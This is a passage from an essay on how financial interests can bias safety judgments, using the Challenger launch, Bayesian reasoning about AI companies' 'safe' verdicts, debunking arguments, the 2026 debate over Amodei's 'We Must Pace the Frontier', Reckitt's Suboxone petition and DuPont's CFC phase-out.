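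The evening before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended by teleconference that NASA not launch with the rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. That flight had also had the worst leakage past a seal. But gas had leaked on a flight at 75°F too, and the seal specialist Roger Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger when asked. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected to setting a new launch rule on the eve of a flight and said it might ground the shuttle until April.

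Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers and told NASA that Thiokol now recommended a launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

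Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". This shift in the burden of proof meant that ambiguous evidence, which would normally have delayed the launch, allowed it. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. It also noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

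Feynman found a similar division over the shuttle as a whole. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. But job title doesn't explain all such differences. For the main engines alone, Marshall's engineers estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000.

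The 24 earlier flights without a loss were weak evidence for management's figure of 1 in 100,000. At that risk, 24 safe flights in a row were almost certain, but even at a risk of 1 in 100 they would happen 79% of the time (0.99²⁴). The record therefore favored management's figure by a factor of only about 1.3, before counting the damaged seals, which were evidence against it.

### Gamblers or believers

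The commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous, according to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the launch to the "normalization of deviance" rather than a knowing gamble. Each time the seals were damaged and the shuttle came home safely, engineers and managers examined the damage and classed it as an acceptable risk, which made the next damage look normal. They followed NASA's official procedures and didn't feel that they were breaking any rules.

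Much of the Rogers Commission's evidence supports Vaughan. The commission had the impression that neither Thiokol's management nor the project managers at Marshall thought the erosion risk critical. Boisjoly himself testified that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions. The commission also described managers who at first didn't see the joint as a problem, later left it unrepaired and finally accepted the risk of flying with it, which is close to her description.

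Normalization explains the years of waivers better than it explains the final evening. By then the engineers had refused to take the next step, and their managers overruled them after an important customer complained. Mulloy didn't tell the senior launch officials about the argument. He testified that he considered the matter settled at his own level, though his silence may look like concealment.

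Repeated success could make anyone complacent, with or without a commercial motive. At NASA, the launch schedule also encouraged complacency. According to Feynman, people altered safety criteria, often with apparently logical arguments, so that they could certify flights in time. The original rule required engines to be tested for twice as long as they would be used. For some turbine blades, NASA later set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the point at which inspectors had found cracks. Defenders of the engine then argued that a cracked blade hadn't failed unless it broke.

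Feynman saw no such decline in the checking of the shuttle's flight software. An independent group took an adversarial attitude to the programmers and treated any late error as very serious. Schedule pressure therefore doesn't have to lower an agency's standards everywhere, though managers had recently suggested cutting back those tests too.

### What an investigator could find

Private messages may reveal a deliberate gamble, as they may reveal any lie. At hearings in 2000, American securities regulators looked for such messages from auditors, and the accounting industry replied that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues answer that proving this for one audit is nearly as hard as proving that smoking caused one smoker's lung cancer. Finding no incriminating memo is some evidence against lying, but hardly any against moral seduction.

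Moral seduction and normalization leave traces across a series of documents, each of which may look acceptable on its own. These traces include repeated waivers, new definitions of failure, and thresholds rewritten after a result that would have crossed them. An investigator can apply the oldest version of a standard to the latest decision. A looser standard may be justified if new tests showed that the old one was too strict. It is more suspicious if the change came before the justification, or if standards only ever change in ways that permit a launch.

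Staff in collective denial may have invested their own savings in the company. The investigator should look for bad news that many people received and nobody acted on, such as a warning that didn't lead anyone to revise a forecast, or an obvious follow-up test that nobody ordered. If staff became more optimistic only after their leaders did, that would fit Bénabou's model, though they may have been deferring to people they thought knew better.

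Evidence of selection can be found in records of hiring, promotion and departure. Interviews with current staff won't reveal it, because those staff may all be honest and may have held the same views for years. If the 20 people in the example had left for reasons unrelated to the release, about six of them would have been opponents, and opposition among the remaining 80 would still be about 30%. To find out that all 20 were opponents, an investigator would need to ask them or have a survey from before they left.

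## Why agreement between safety and profit hides the motive

An investigator inside a company could look for these traces in old waivers, staff surveys and hiring records. Outsiders usually have only the company's conclusion. When safety and profit agree, that conclusion reveals little about the motive, and Bayes' rule shows how little.

### What one verdict reveals

Suppose a company has tested a new model and is about to call it safe or unsafe to release. Its judgment may track the evidence, so that it would have been different had the evidence been different. Or it may track incentives, so that the company nearly always reaches the profitable conclusion. Real companies fall somewhere in between, but the two extremes keep the arithmetic short. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

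odds after a result = odds before it × [P(result | tracks evidence) / P(result | tracks incentives)]

The odds are the probability that the judgment tracks the evidence divided by the probability that it tracks incentives. An observer who has no idea which kind of company this is starts with even odds, or 1.

Suppose a company that tracks the evidence says "safe" 60% of the time, one that tracks its incentives says "safe" 95% of the time, and an observer initially considers the two equally likely. If the company says "safe", the odds that it tracks the evidence fall to 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, which is a probability of 39%. If it says "unsafe", the odds rise to 0.40/0.05, or 8, which is a probability of 89%. The profitable verdict shifts the observer's estimate by 11 percentage points and the unprofitable one by 39, but the observer will hear the profitable one more than three times out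 of four. The same reasoning would apply with the labels swapped if calling the model dangerous were the profitable course.

A real bias may be much smaller than this. Moore and colleagues' auditors approved the accounts 29% of the time when they were on the company's side and 21% of the time when they were on the investor's. Someone who started with even odds on which side an auditor was on, and learned only that the auditor had approved the accounts, should put the chance that the auditor was on the investor's side at 21/(21 + 29), or 42%.

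The result also depends on how dangerous models are. While models are too weak to do serious harm, a company that tracks the evidence will call almost all of them safe. If that company and one that tracks incentives both say "safe" 95% of the time, the verdict is no evidence of motive. If only 20% of models are safe, the chance that a company saying "safe" tracks the evidence is 17%. A "safe" verdict should therefore become more suspicious as models become more capable, unless safeguards also improve.

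Several verdicts are more informative than one. At the original rates, five "safe" verdicts in a row would leave a 9% chance that the company tracks the evidence, while four "safe" and one "unsafe" would leave 56%. These figures assume the verdicts are independent, but a company's models tend to resemble one another.

### Diagnostic value

The observer can learn more from a check whose result depends on the motive. Suppose a company passes such a check 90% of the time if its judgment tracks the evidence and 30% of the time if it tracks incentives. After a "safe" verdict, the chance that the judgment tracks the evidence is 39%. Passing the check raises that chance to 65%, and failing lowers it to 8%.

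The diagnostic value of a result is how many times more likely that result is if the judgment tracks the evidence than if it tracks incentives. The observer multiplies the odds that the judgment tracks the evidence by this number.

| Result | If the judgment tracks evidence | If it tracks incentives | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company says "safe" | 60% | 95% | 0.63 |
| Company says "unsafe" | 40% | 5% | 8 |
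| Company passes the check | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Company fails the check | 10% | 70% | 0.14 |

A result with a diagnostic value of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and many things that sound reassuring have a value close to 1. If 95% of companies that track the evidence publish a long technical report, and so do 90% of those that track incentives, the report has a value of 1.06. It raises the observer's probability that the company tracks the evidence from 39% to 40%. Sincerity is about as weak a signal, because motivated reasoners are sincere too. Refusing a check also has diagnostic value, since a company that expects to fail has more reason to refuse.

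People who agree on the value of a check can still disagree about the company. After a "safe" verdict and a pass, someone who was 80% sure beforehand that the company tracks the evidence should be 88% sure, while someone who was 20% sure should be 32% sure.

Multiplying the two values assumes that, for each kind of company, the chance of passing is the same whatever the verdict. A consultant who reads only the company's own report and always endorses it would violate that assumption. The endorsement would be certain either way, so its value would be exactly 1, though it might look like a second opinion. Bolte and Fan (2022) found that people are prone to this mistake. They gave participants repeated signals about their performance on an IQ test, some of which might have come from the same source. Participants underestimated how likely identical signals were to share a source, especially when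 the news was good. A company could easily count a welcome result twice in the same way.

### What the company would have said otherwise

How often a given company would call a dangerous model safe is a hypothetical question, so nobody can look up the answer. Philosophers have studied questions of this kind in trying to define knowledge. In his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, Robert Nozick proposed the sensitivity condition, which says that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. A thermometer stuck at 20°C is right on a mild day, but nobody can learn the temperature from it, because it would also show 20°C in a frost. By this condition, a company that would have called its model safe even if the model were dangerous does not know that the model is safe, even if it is.

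A grandmother knows that her visiting grandson is well because she can see him. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. To handle such cases, Nozick refined the condition to ask what a person would have believed if the belief were false and they had used the same method.

This refinement matters for a company that runs a sound trial but would have ignored an unfavorable result. Suppose the trial shows that a model gives novices no help with a biological weapon, but the executives would have found some other argument for release if it had shown the opposite. An outsider who can see the trial's results can rely on them, but can't rely on the verdict alone, because the company would have reached it either way.

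It is also hard to say which alternative evidence to imagine. A company that would excuse a model slightly above a capability threshold might still stop one that gave working instructions for a nerve agent to anyone who asked. Kunda found that people give up a conclusion when they can't make a persuasive case for it, so most motivated reasoners are probably insensitive to evidence only up to a point. When critics allege that a company would have said "safe" whatever the evidence, they should mean any evidence that might realistically have turned up.

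It makes more sense to ask what the company would have concluded from different evidence, with its commercial interest still in place, than to ask what it would have concluded without that interest. Critics may prefer the second question, but Vavova (2016) points out in *Irrelevant Influences* that such questions sometimes have no answer, because the believer would never have existed without the influence. Without the prospect of profit, investors would not have paid for the model, and there would be nothing to judge.

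Experimenters can sometimes detect a motive by changing only the order in which people learn things. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that rational and motivated learning often look alike. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule should reach the same belief whatever order the information comes in, but the order may matter if one piece of information changes how a person wants to read the rest. Little and Nunnari applied this to real endorsements of ballot propositions, randomly varying both the party behind an endorsement and when participants learned of it. A company could adapt the idea by telling half its assessors the launch date before they read the test results and the other half afterwards. Because both halves would read the same results, the results could not explain a difference in their conclusions.

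### When the tests are at fault

A judgment can track the evidence and still fail Nozick's condition, because the evidence may be poor. Two safety teams could each pass 90% of dangerous models for different reasons. One team has a test that detects only 10% of them, and reports every detection. The other has a test that detects 90%, but explains away eight out of nine detections. Someone who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell which team was which.

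The two teams need different remedies. A test that detects 90% of dangerous models would cut the honest team's misses from 90% to 10%, but it would not help the other team, which already has such a test and ignores it. An independent analyst who read both teams' raw results would agree with the honest team's verdicts and object to most of the other team's.

Motive can also affect the choice of test. A team may keep using a weak test because it never causes trouble. An independent analyst would then find nothing wrong with how the team read the results, and would have to find out who chose the test, which harder ones the team considered, and why the team rejected them.

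### The debunking argument

Critics who say that a company's interests explain its verdict are making a debunking argument. According to Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, philosophers use such arguments in disputes over subjects as different as color, mathematics and religion. They all go from a claim about what does or doesn't explain a belief to a criticism of that belief. Against an AI company, the argument runs:

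1. The company would have called the model safe whatever the evidence.
2. A verdict that a company would give whatever the evidence supports nothing.
3. So this verdict gives no support to the claim that the model is safe.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) sets out the general form of a debunking argument. It combines a causal premise about what produced a belief with an epistemic premise that this process was "off track", meaning that it doesn't follow the truth. Kahane's example is a doting mother who admires what her son does but would admire the opposite just as much, so her praise shouldn't be taken as evidence about him.

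If a company is equally likely to call a model "safe" whether the model is safe or dangerous, then by Bayes' rule its claim shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger.

The causal premise claims much more, because an off-track cause debunks a belief only if it leaves no room for anything that follows the truth. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no objection to relativity. Profit explains why a company built its model and why it ran safety tests at all, and neither fact counts against the results. A wish can even lead someone to good evidence. A company in a hurry to launch might pay for a better trial to settle the matter, and its verdict could then rest on that trial, provided the hurry didn't distort how the company ran it.

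Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that the model is dangerous. Inferring that a belief is false from its origin is the genetic fallacy. Kahane mentions speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, readers would still have to examine his arguments to find out whether he was right.

The earlier figures show how debunking changes an estimate. Suppose that 60% of models are safe and companies that track the evidence never make mistakes. When a company of unknown motive says its model is safe, the chance that the model is safe rises from 60% to 75%. If the observer then learns for certain that the company tracks incentives, the chance returns to 60%, its value before the company said anything.

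Kahane thinks a belief's origin matters most when no further reasons can be given for it. If a company publishes its methods and results in full, other experts can evaluate them without caring who wrote them. But many risk assessments depend partly on a judgment call that outsiders can't repeat, so they have to trust the person who made it.

### From an interest to a bias

A commercial interest in a conclusion does not show that the interest caused anyone to believe it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory explains the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, a company's staff may believe that their model is safe because the tests went well, and their interest in the launch may not have affected that belief.

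A belief that serves the believer's interests is still open to suspicion, even when the believer is honest and argues well. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip imagines a billionaire who sincerely concludes, from respectable arguments, that income tax is theft. Because the belief suits his interests, it is more plausible that they helped to produce it. Worsnip also describes a socialist politician who supports trade barriers because they protect union members' jobs. He would hate to think that the barriers harm poor people abroad, and he finds the economists who say they do unconvincing.

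The politician's belief spares him a choice between two things he cares about. When safety and profit agree, people at an AI company who care about both its success and public safety also avoid having to choose. This gives them a reason to want safety and profit to agree, even if they own no stock.

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines how someone could properly conclude that an opponent is biased. It isn't enough to reason that, since one's own view is correct and the opponent has the same evidence and abilities, only bias can explain the opponent's mistake. Anyone could use that argument to dismiss any opponent, including one who knows more. A critic who is sure that a model is dangerous, and infers from this that the company must be fooling itself, is reasoning this way. The inference is better when the evidence is overwhelming, as it is against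 members of the Flat Earth Society, but evidence about the risks of a new AI model is rarely that strong.

Ballantyne finds a more useful approach in an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A listener at a school music contest hears the man in the next seat insist that Aksel played better than Kirsten, then learns that he is Aksel's father. She can discount his opinion without relying on her own view of the performances, because parents tend to overrate their children. But if the father is also a professional contest judge trained to avoid favoritism, she can no longer discount it on that basis. To infer bias, Ballantyne therefore requires a factor that tends to bias such judgments, evidence that it applies to this person, and no known factor that would counteract it. For an AI company, the critic would have to consider liability for accidents, outside testers, and staff whose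 reputations depend on being right. These may be too weak to offset the financial incentive, but the critic needs to show that they are.

The company also has to decide whether its own interest is a reason to doubt its conclusion. Vavova imagines a person who reads data on pet therapy for sick elderly patients, finds the evidence that it works overwhelming, and buys his grandmother a dog. The experimenters then tell him that they used hidden images to push half the participants towards this conclusion, but won't say which half. He can't reasonably argue that he must have been in the other half because pet therapy works. Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments and evidence for it.

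An executive who said, "We wanted the model to be safe, but fortunately it is safe," would make the same mistake as the dog buyer. The executive would do better to cite other evidence, such as a good record of predicting how earlier models behaved.

Staff at rival companies could ask themselves whether they would hold the same views if they had joined a competitor. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a certain philosophical distinction and Harvard graduates to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. He had gone to Oxford almost on a whim. Vavova argues that Cohen should have become less confident in his view if he thought the two schools equally good, but not if he had independent reason to think that Harvard's students were more in awe of their teachers. A safety researcher who believes her own company has the most responsible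 approach, and who nearly took a job at a competitor, is in much the same position.

White worries that demanding independent support for our own reasoning leads to general skepticism, because nobody can check all their beliefs without relying on some of them. Vavova replies that people need to revise their beliefs only when they have independent reason to think they are unreliable, not whenever they lack independent proof of their reliability. The mere possibility that money has influenced a company's judgment is therefore not enough to require revising it. Experiments like the one with the auditors make some influence probable, but the measured effect was modest and may call for only a modest loss of confidence.

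White also suggests that the worry about such influences is really a worry about disagreement. Vavova objects that everyone might share the same bias. If all the leading AI companies agreed that their models were safe, their agreement would be weak evidence, because they all profit from that conclusion.

In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi describes "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from is worrying but doesn't justify giving it up. Yarandi argues that it still gives the person a reason to address the worry. Many cases where safety and profit agree are probably gray, and the reasonable response is to look for a check with high diagnostic value.

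### The same argument against safety nonprofits

Nonprofits that warn about AI have an interest too, since one that announced the danger was small might lose many of its donors. An AI company can therefore use the debunking argument against a nonprofit, saying that it would have called the model dangerous whatever the evidence, so its warning is no evidence that the model is dangerous.

Suppose the nonprofit is as likely to track incentives as the company is. When it tracks incentives, it says "dangerous" 95% of the time, and when it tracks the evidence, it is never wrong. If the company says "safe" and the nonprofit independently says "dangerous", the two verdicts cancel out, and the chance that the model is safe stays at 60%. A "safe" verdict from the nonprofit alone would raise that chance to 97%, and a "dangerous" verdict from the company alone would lower it to 7%.

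The nonprofit's defenders can rightly reply that its staff have much less money at stake. They earn salaries, and many could earn more at an AI company, while a company's founders and early employees may make fortunes. But not everyone at a nonprofit could get a job at an AI company, and people also want to keep their friends, their standing and the feeling that their work matters. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, attributes much of the lasting disagreement among intelligent, truth-seeking people to motivated reasoning and confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes.

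Some campaigners point out that they held their views long before anyone paid them. This is good evidence that money didn't create the views, but it doesn't rule out a selection effect, because donors choose whom to fund from among people already alarmed. Company founders who always thought they could build AI safely can offer the same defense, and investors selected them too.

Kahane accepts that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. An accusation of bias based on interest alone is weak evidence, since anyone can make it about either side without looking at what that side has done. This doesn't mean that both sides are equally biased. The philosophy article *Bias Defended* argues that an unbiased believer is generally in a better position than a biased one to resist doubts raised by disagreement. To find out which side is less biased, an observer would have to compare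 their records, including whether the nonprofit has ever withdrawn a warning and whether the company has ever held back a product it could have sold.

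## Tests an outsider can run: timing, disinterested agreement and costly choices

Much of a company's record is public. An outsider with no access to its files can still read what its leaders said years ago, find out what other experts think, and look at what the company did when safety cost it money. Each of these gives a test of a risk judgment:

- Timing. Did the company's leaders hold the belief before they had an interest in it? If it changed later, did it change with the evidence or with the money?
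- Disinterested agreement. Do people who know the subject, and gain nothing from the belief, share it?
- Costly choices. What did the company do when the safe course and the profitable course came apart?

An early statement is good evidence against bias, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of bias. Suppose 40% of executives whose belief tracks the evidence put that belief on record before they had a stake in it, compared with 10% of those whose belief follows their stake. Finding an early statement then has a diagnostic value of 4 (40% divided by 10%), while finding none has a value of 0.67 (60% divided by 90%). If the evidence is new, the lack of an early statement isn't evidence of bias at all, since nobody could have warned in 2015 about a fault in a model trained in 2026.

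Agreement from outsiders is informative only if they based their opinion on something other than the company's reports. They may also have non-financial interests, as the staff of safety nonprofits do.

A choice is costly to the extent that the company expected to lose more than it would gain. A restaurant that throws out a doubtful batch of oysters loses the price of the oysters. If it does so in front of a newspaper photographer, the publicity may be worth more than the oysters.

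### The dispute over "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slowing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, summarizes the plan: AI companies would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The sequel also proposes legislation along these lines, including speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

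The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the September essay. TechRadar's opinion column *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of them had named a model they would delay as a result.

Many people took the warnings for a commercial ploy. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes that some suspected the companies of advertising how powerful their products are, or of distracting the public from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular accusation was regulatory capture, in which established companies get rules that suit them and shut out everyone else. Alexander thinks all of these explanations are clearly false, and gives three arguments.

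Experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for helping to invent deep learning, have become campaigners. The third winner, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

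The warnings do well on this test, which looks for agreement from disinterested people. Hinton is a slightly imperfect example because he worked at Google until 2023, but he gave up the job to speak freely. Other researchers have left AI companies and forfeited valuable stock. Academics have interests too. An alarming field attracts grants and attention, but many academics also hope for jobs or funding from the companies, and it isn't obvious whether these interests make them more or less likely to warn of danger. The survey at least makes it hard to believe that the companies invented the danger to sell shares in 2026.

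Alexander also argues from timing. He cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped competing organizations could be made to cooperate. The 2013 record is especially useful because people often misremember when they came to believe something. In his essay, Amodei dates his work on AI's risks only to 2016.

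Early belief doesn't rule out a selection effect, and the record covers only what Amodei believed then. A person who worried about superintelligence in 2013 could still misjudge a particular model in 2026 because a launch depended on the judgment.

Alexander's last argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that tells the public its product might kill everyone risks frightening its customers and provoking much harsher laws than it wants. But this counts only against a deliberate plan. Motivated reasoning doesn't require one, so people can come to hold a belief that any competent strategist would have told them to avoid.

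### A real danger and a convenient remedy

A dentist may be right that a tooth is decaying and still recommend an expensive crown where a filling would do. The X-ray that shows the decay doesn't show that the patient needs a crown, and neither does the fact that the dentist worried about tooth decay as a student.

Nearly all of Alexander's evidence concerns the danger, but the more careful critics accept the danger and object to the remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says outright that Amodei believes what he writes, and agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. He objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic. They would require every company to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so rivals would bear most of the new expense. Karpf also predicts that Anthropic will revise the proposals whenever they get in its way, and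 outsiders will be able to check that prediction.

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it was received coolly outside Anthropic. Opponents of most regulation would be expected to dislike the plan, so it is more informative that some people who want regulation dislike it too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation. Karpf would prefer the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, to make the companies pay for the harm their products do.

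Disinterested agreement therefore supports the remedy less than it supports the claim of danger. The timing test has to be applied to each part of the remedy separately. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy. In a *New Yorker* passage that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalls proposing a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors. So the idea of coordinating the industry is older than Anthropic, and at least one executive thought it commercially useless at the time. That is good evidence for this part of the remedy, but not for the export controls or for the judgment that a general pause would be a mistake, which also lets Anthropic keep working.

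Karpf also applies a test of cost, arguing that if Amodei were really so worried, he would have delayed Anthropic's stock market listing, which he didn't do. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Amodei believes that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices, especially when it leads the industry. Someone who sincerely believed that would want the money from a listing as much as someone who only wanted to be rich.

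But Amodei's theory is very convenient for the head of a leading AI company. If commercial success makes the world safer, almost any profitable decision can count as a safety measure, and outsiders lose most of their chances to see profit and safety conflict. Amodei admits to "a real tension", because being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. To test that promise, outsiders would need to know what evidence would convince the company of that.

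Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest are sometimes aligned, so Karpf goes too far in the other direction when he writes, in a newsletter about his article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that they "are not, and cannot be, aligned". Two older cases, one from the drug industry and one from the chemical industry, show how differently a profitable warning can turn out.

### Suboxone tablets

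Suboxone is a treatment for opioid addiction. Reckitt Benckiser Pharmaceuticals first sold it as tablets, and in 2010 added a film that dissolves under the tongue. Other manufacturers were preparing cheap generic versions of the tablets, but couldn't yet copy the film.

On September 18, 2012, Reckitt told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it would stop selling the tablets because small children were swallowing them. A week later it petitioned the FDA to refuse any competing product that lacked child-resistant packs holding each dose separately or extra education for patients and doctors. It also asked the agency not to approve any generics until the FDA had decided whether Reckitt had withdrawn the tablets for safety reasons. If the FDA had decided that it had, the generic tablets would have had no approved original to copy.

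Suboxone is a real danger to children because one of its ingredients, buprenorphine, can stop their breathing. Reckitt cited a study that found 7.8 times as many accidental exposures among children under six for Suboxone tablets as for the film. A statement by Reckitt Benckiser said it had received the analysis three days before it wrote to the FDA. Its medical director, Tim Baxter, told HMP Global Learning Network that the petition coincided with the arrival of these data, and denied that it was meant to hold off competitors.

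The FDA replied on February 22, 2013, in a letter that appears as an exhibit to the FTC's *Petition of the Federal Trade Commission* (2014). It agreed that accidental exposures had been falling, but found no evidence that separate packaging was the reason. Stronger warnings, a new guide for patients and better advice from doctors had arrived at about the same time. In 112 of the 131 cases where the agency could tell how much the child had swallowed, the amount was one tablet or film, or less, so a pack that limited a child to a single dose would have made little difference to the amount.

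The FDA also considered Reckitt's behavior in the letter. The company knew that exposure rates had risen until at least early 2010 and that a child had died in June of that year, but it went on selling the tablets in bottles for more than two years. In August 2012 it told the FDA that its safety program was working and needed no changes. One month later it announced the withdrawal, close to the date when it expected generic competition. Reckitt could estimate that date because it had been negotiating a joint safety program with the generic manufacturers. The FDA wrote that the timing "cannot be ignored".

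GaBI Online's *FDA approves generic opiate-dependency drugs* (2013) reports that the agency denied all the requests and approved two generic versions the same day. The agency could have rejected the petition as a delaying tactic if it had also found that the petition raised no valid scientific issue. Instead, it answered the scientific claims on their merits and referred the question of motive to the FTC. In June, the FDA's *Determination* (2013) confirmed that Reckitt had not withdrawn the tablets for safety reasons.

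Reckitt's withdrawal cost it less than it appeared to. The company was giving up a product that people were buying, but it was about to lose much of that market to generics anyway, and patients who switched to the film first would be using something the generics couldn't replace. It also kept distributing the tablets until March 2013.

The prosecutions came years later, after Reckitt had turned the business into a separate company, Indivior. A federal grand jury indicted Indivior in 2019 over its marketing of the film, and Reckitt agreed to pay up to $1.4 billion to settle the government's claims without admitting wrongdoing. In 2020 an Indivior subsidiary pleaded guilty to making false statements to the Massachusetts Medicaid program about the film's safety around children. Two former executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors. The false statements were part of a sales effort in one state,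 so the plea doesn't establish whether the people who wrote the petition believed it. It does show that a profitable safety claim can come from lying as well as from motivated reasoning.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont resisted regulation for twelve years, then supported international limits. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, and said that it had followed the science.

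In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests. CFCs had become a poor business because American consumers turned against aerosols in the 1970s, leaving manufacturers with too much capacity and unable to raise prices. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them, but few customers would pay that while CFCs were available, so only regulation could create the market.

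The table combines the dates in that history with the patent dates given by the environmental website Dialogue Earth.

| Period | Science | Substitutes and profits | DuPont's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory | CFCs are a growing business | Opposes regulation, but promises to stop production if credible research shows a significant threat |
| 1976–80 | A National Academy of Sciences report predicts 16% ozone loss | Identifies the substitute HFC-134a in 1976 and patents a process for making it in 1980 | Helps to organize an industry alliance against further rules |
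| Early 1980s | New reports lower the estimate to 2–4% | Stops funding its research on alternatives | Faces little pressure to change |
| 1985–86 | British scientists discover the Antarctic ozone hole | CFCs earn little, and substitutes promise more | Supports international limits from September 1986 |
| 1987–88 | Aircraft measurements link chlorine to the hole, and a panel finds ozone loss over the Northern Hemisphere | Applies for more than 20 patents on alternatives shortly before and after the 1987 treaty | Supports the treaty, then announces a complete phase-out in March 1988 |

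The timing test is inconclusive here because DuPont's financial incentives changed along with the evidence. The company's interest in substitutes fell when the science seemed less worrying and rose when it seemed more worrying, as we would expect if it was following the evidence. But worrying science also made regulation more likely, and regulation made substitutes profitable.

Two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence in the summer of 1986. Using models much like those in a World Meteorological Organization report, they concluded that growing production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. So DuPont had a technical case for limits before it supported them. In 1988, the company decided on a phase-out within days of the panel's report, and a DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effect that week.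 Maxwell and Briscoe reply that management had already decided in 1986 that the company's future lay in substitutes. If so, there was no need to discuss the financial effect in 1988.

Disinterested agreement is much more helpful. Atmospheric scientists with no commercial stake in CFCs were the first to warn of the danger, and American regulators and environmental groups wanted faster action than DuPont did. In 1987 DuPont still held that the science justified limiting production but not cutting it immediately. It had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the Environmental Protection Agency wanted about ten. If DuPont's interests biased its view of the danger, they made it too complacent for most of this period.

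The warning was right. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reports that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that DuPont came to support, has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals. DuPont's phase-out helped the ozone layer heal, according to a teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026). An observer in 1986 who rejected DuPont's position because it was about to become profitable would have been seriously mistaken.

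DuPont was less reliable on the remedy. It planned to replace as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, related chemicals that do less damage to ozone. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, a DuPont spokesman warned Congress to be skeptical of claims that other technologies could do every job in the near term. Congress limited HCFCs anyway. Electronics manufacturers, whom DuPont had hoped to supply with a substitute solvent, switched to water-based cleaning or processes that needed no cleaning.

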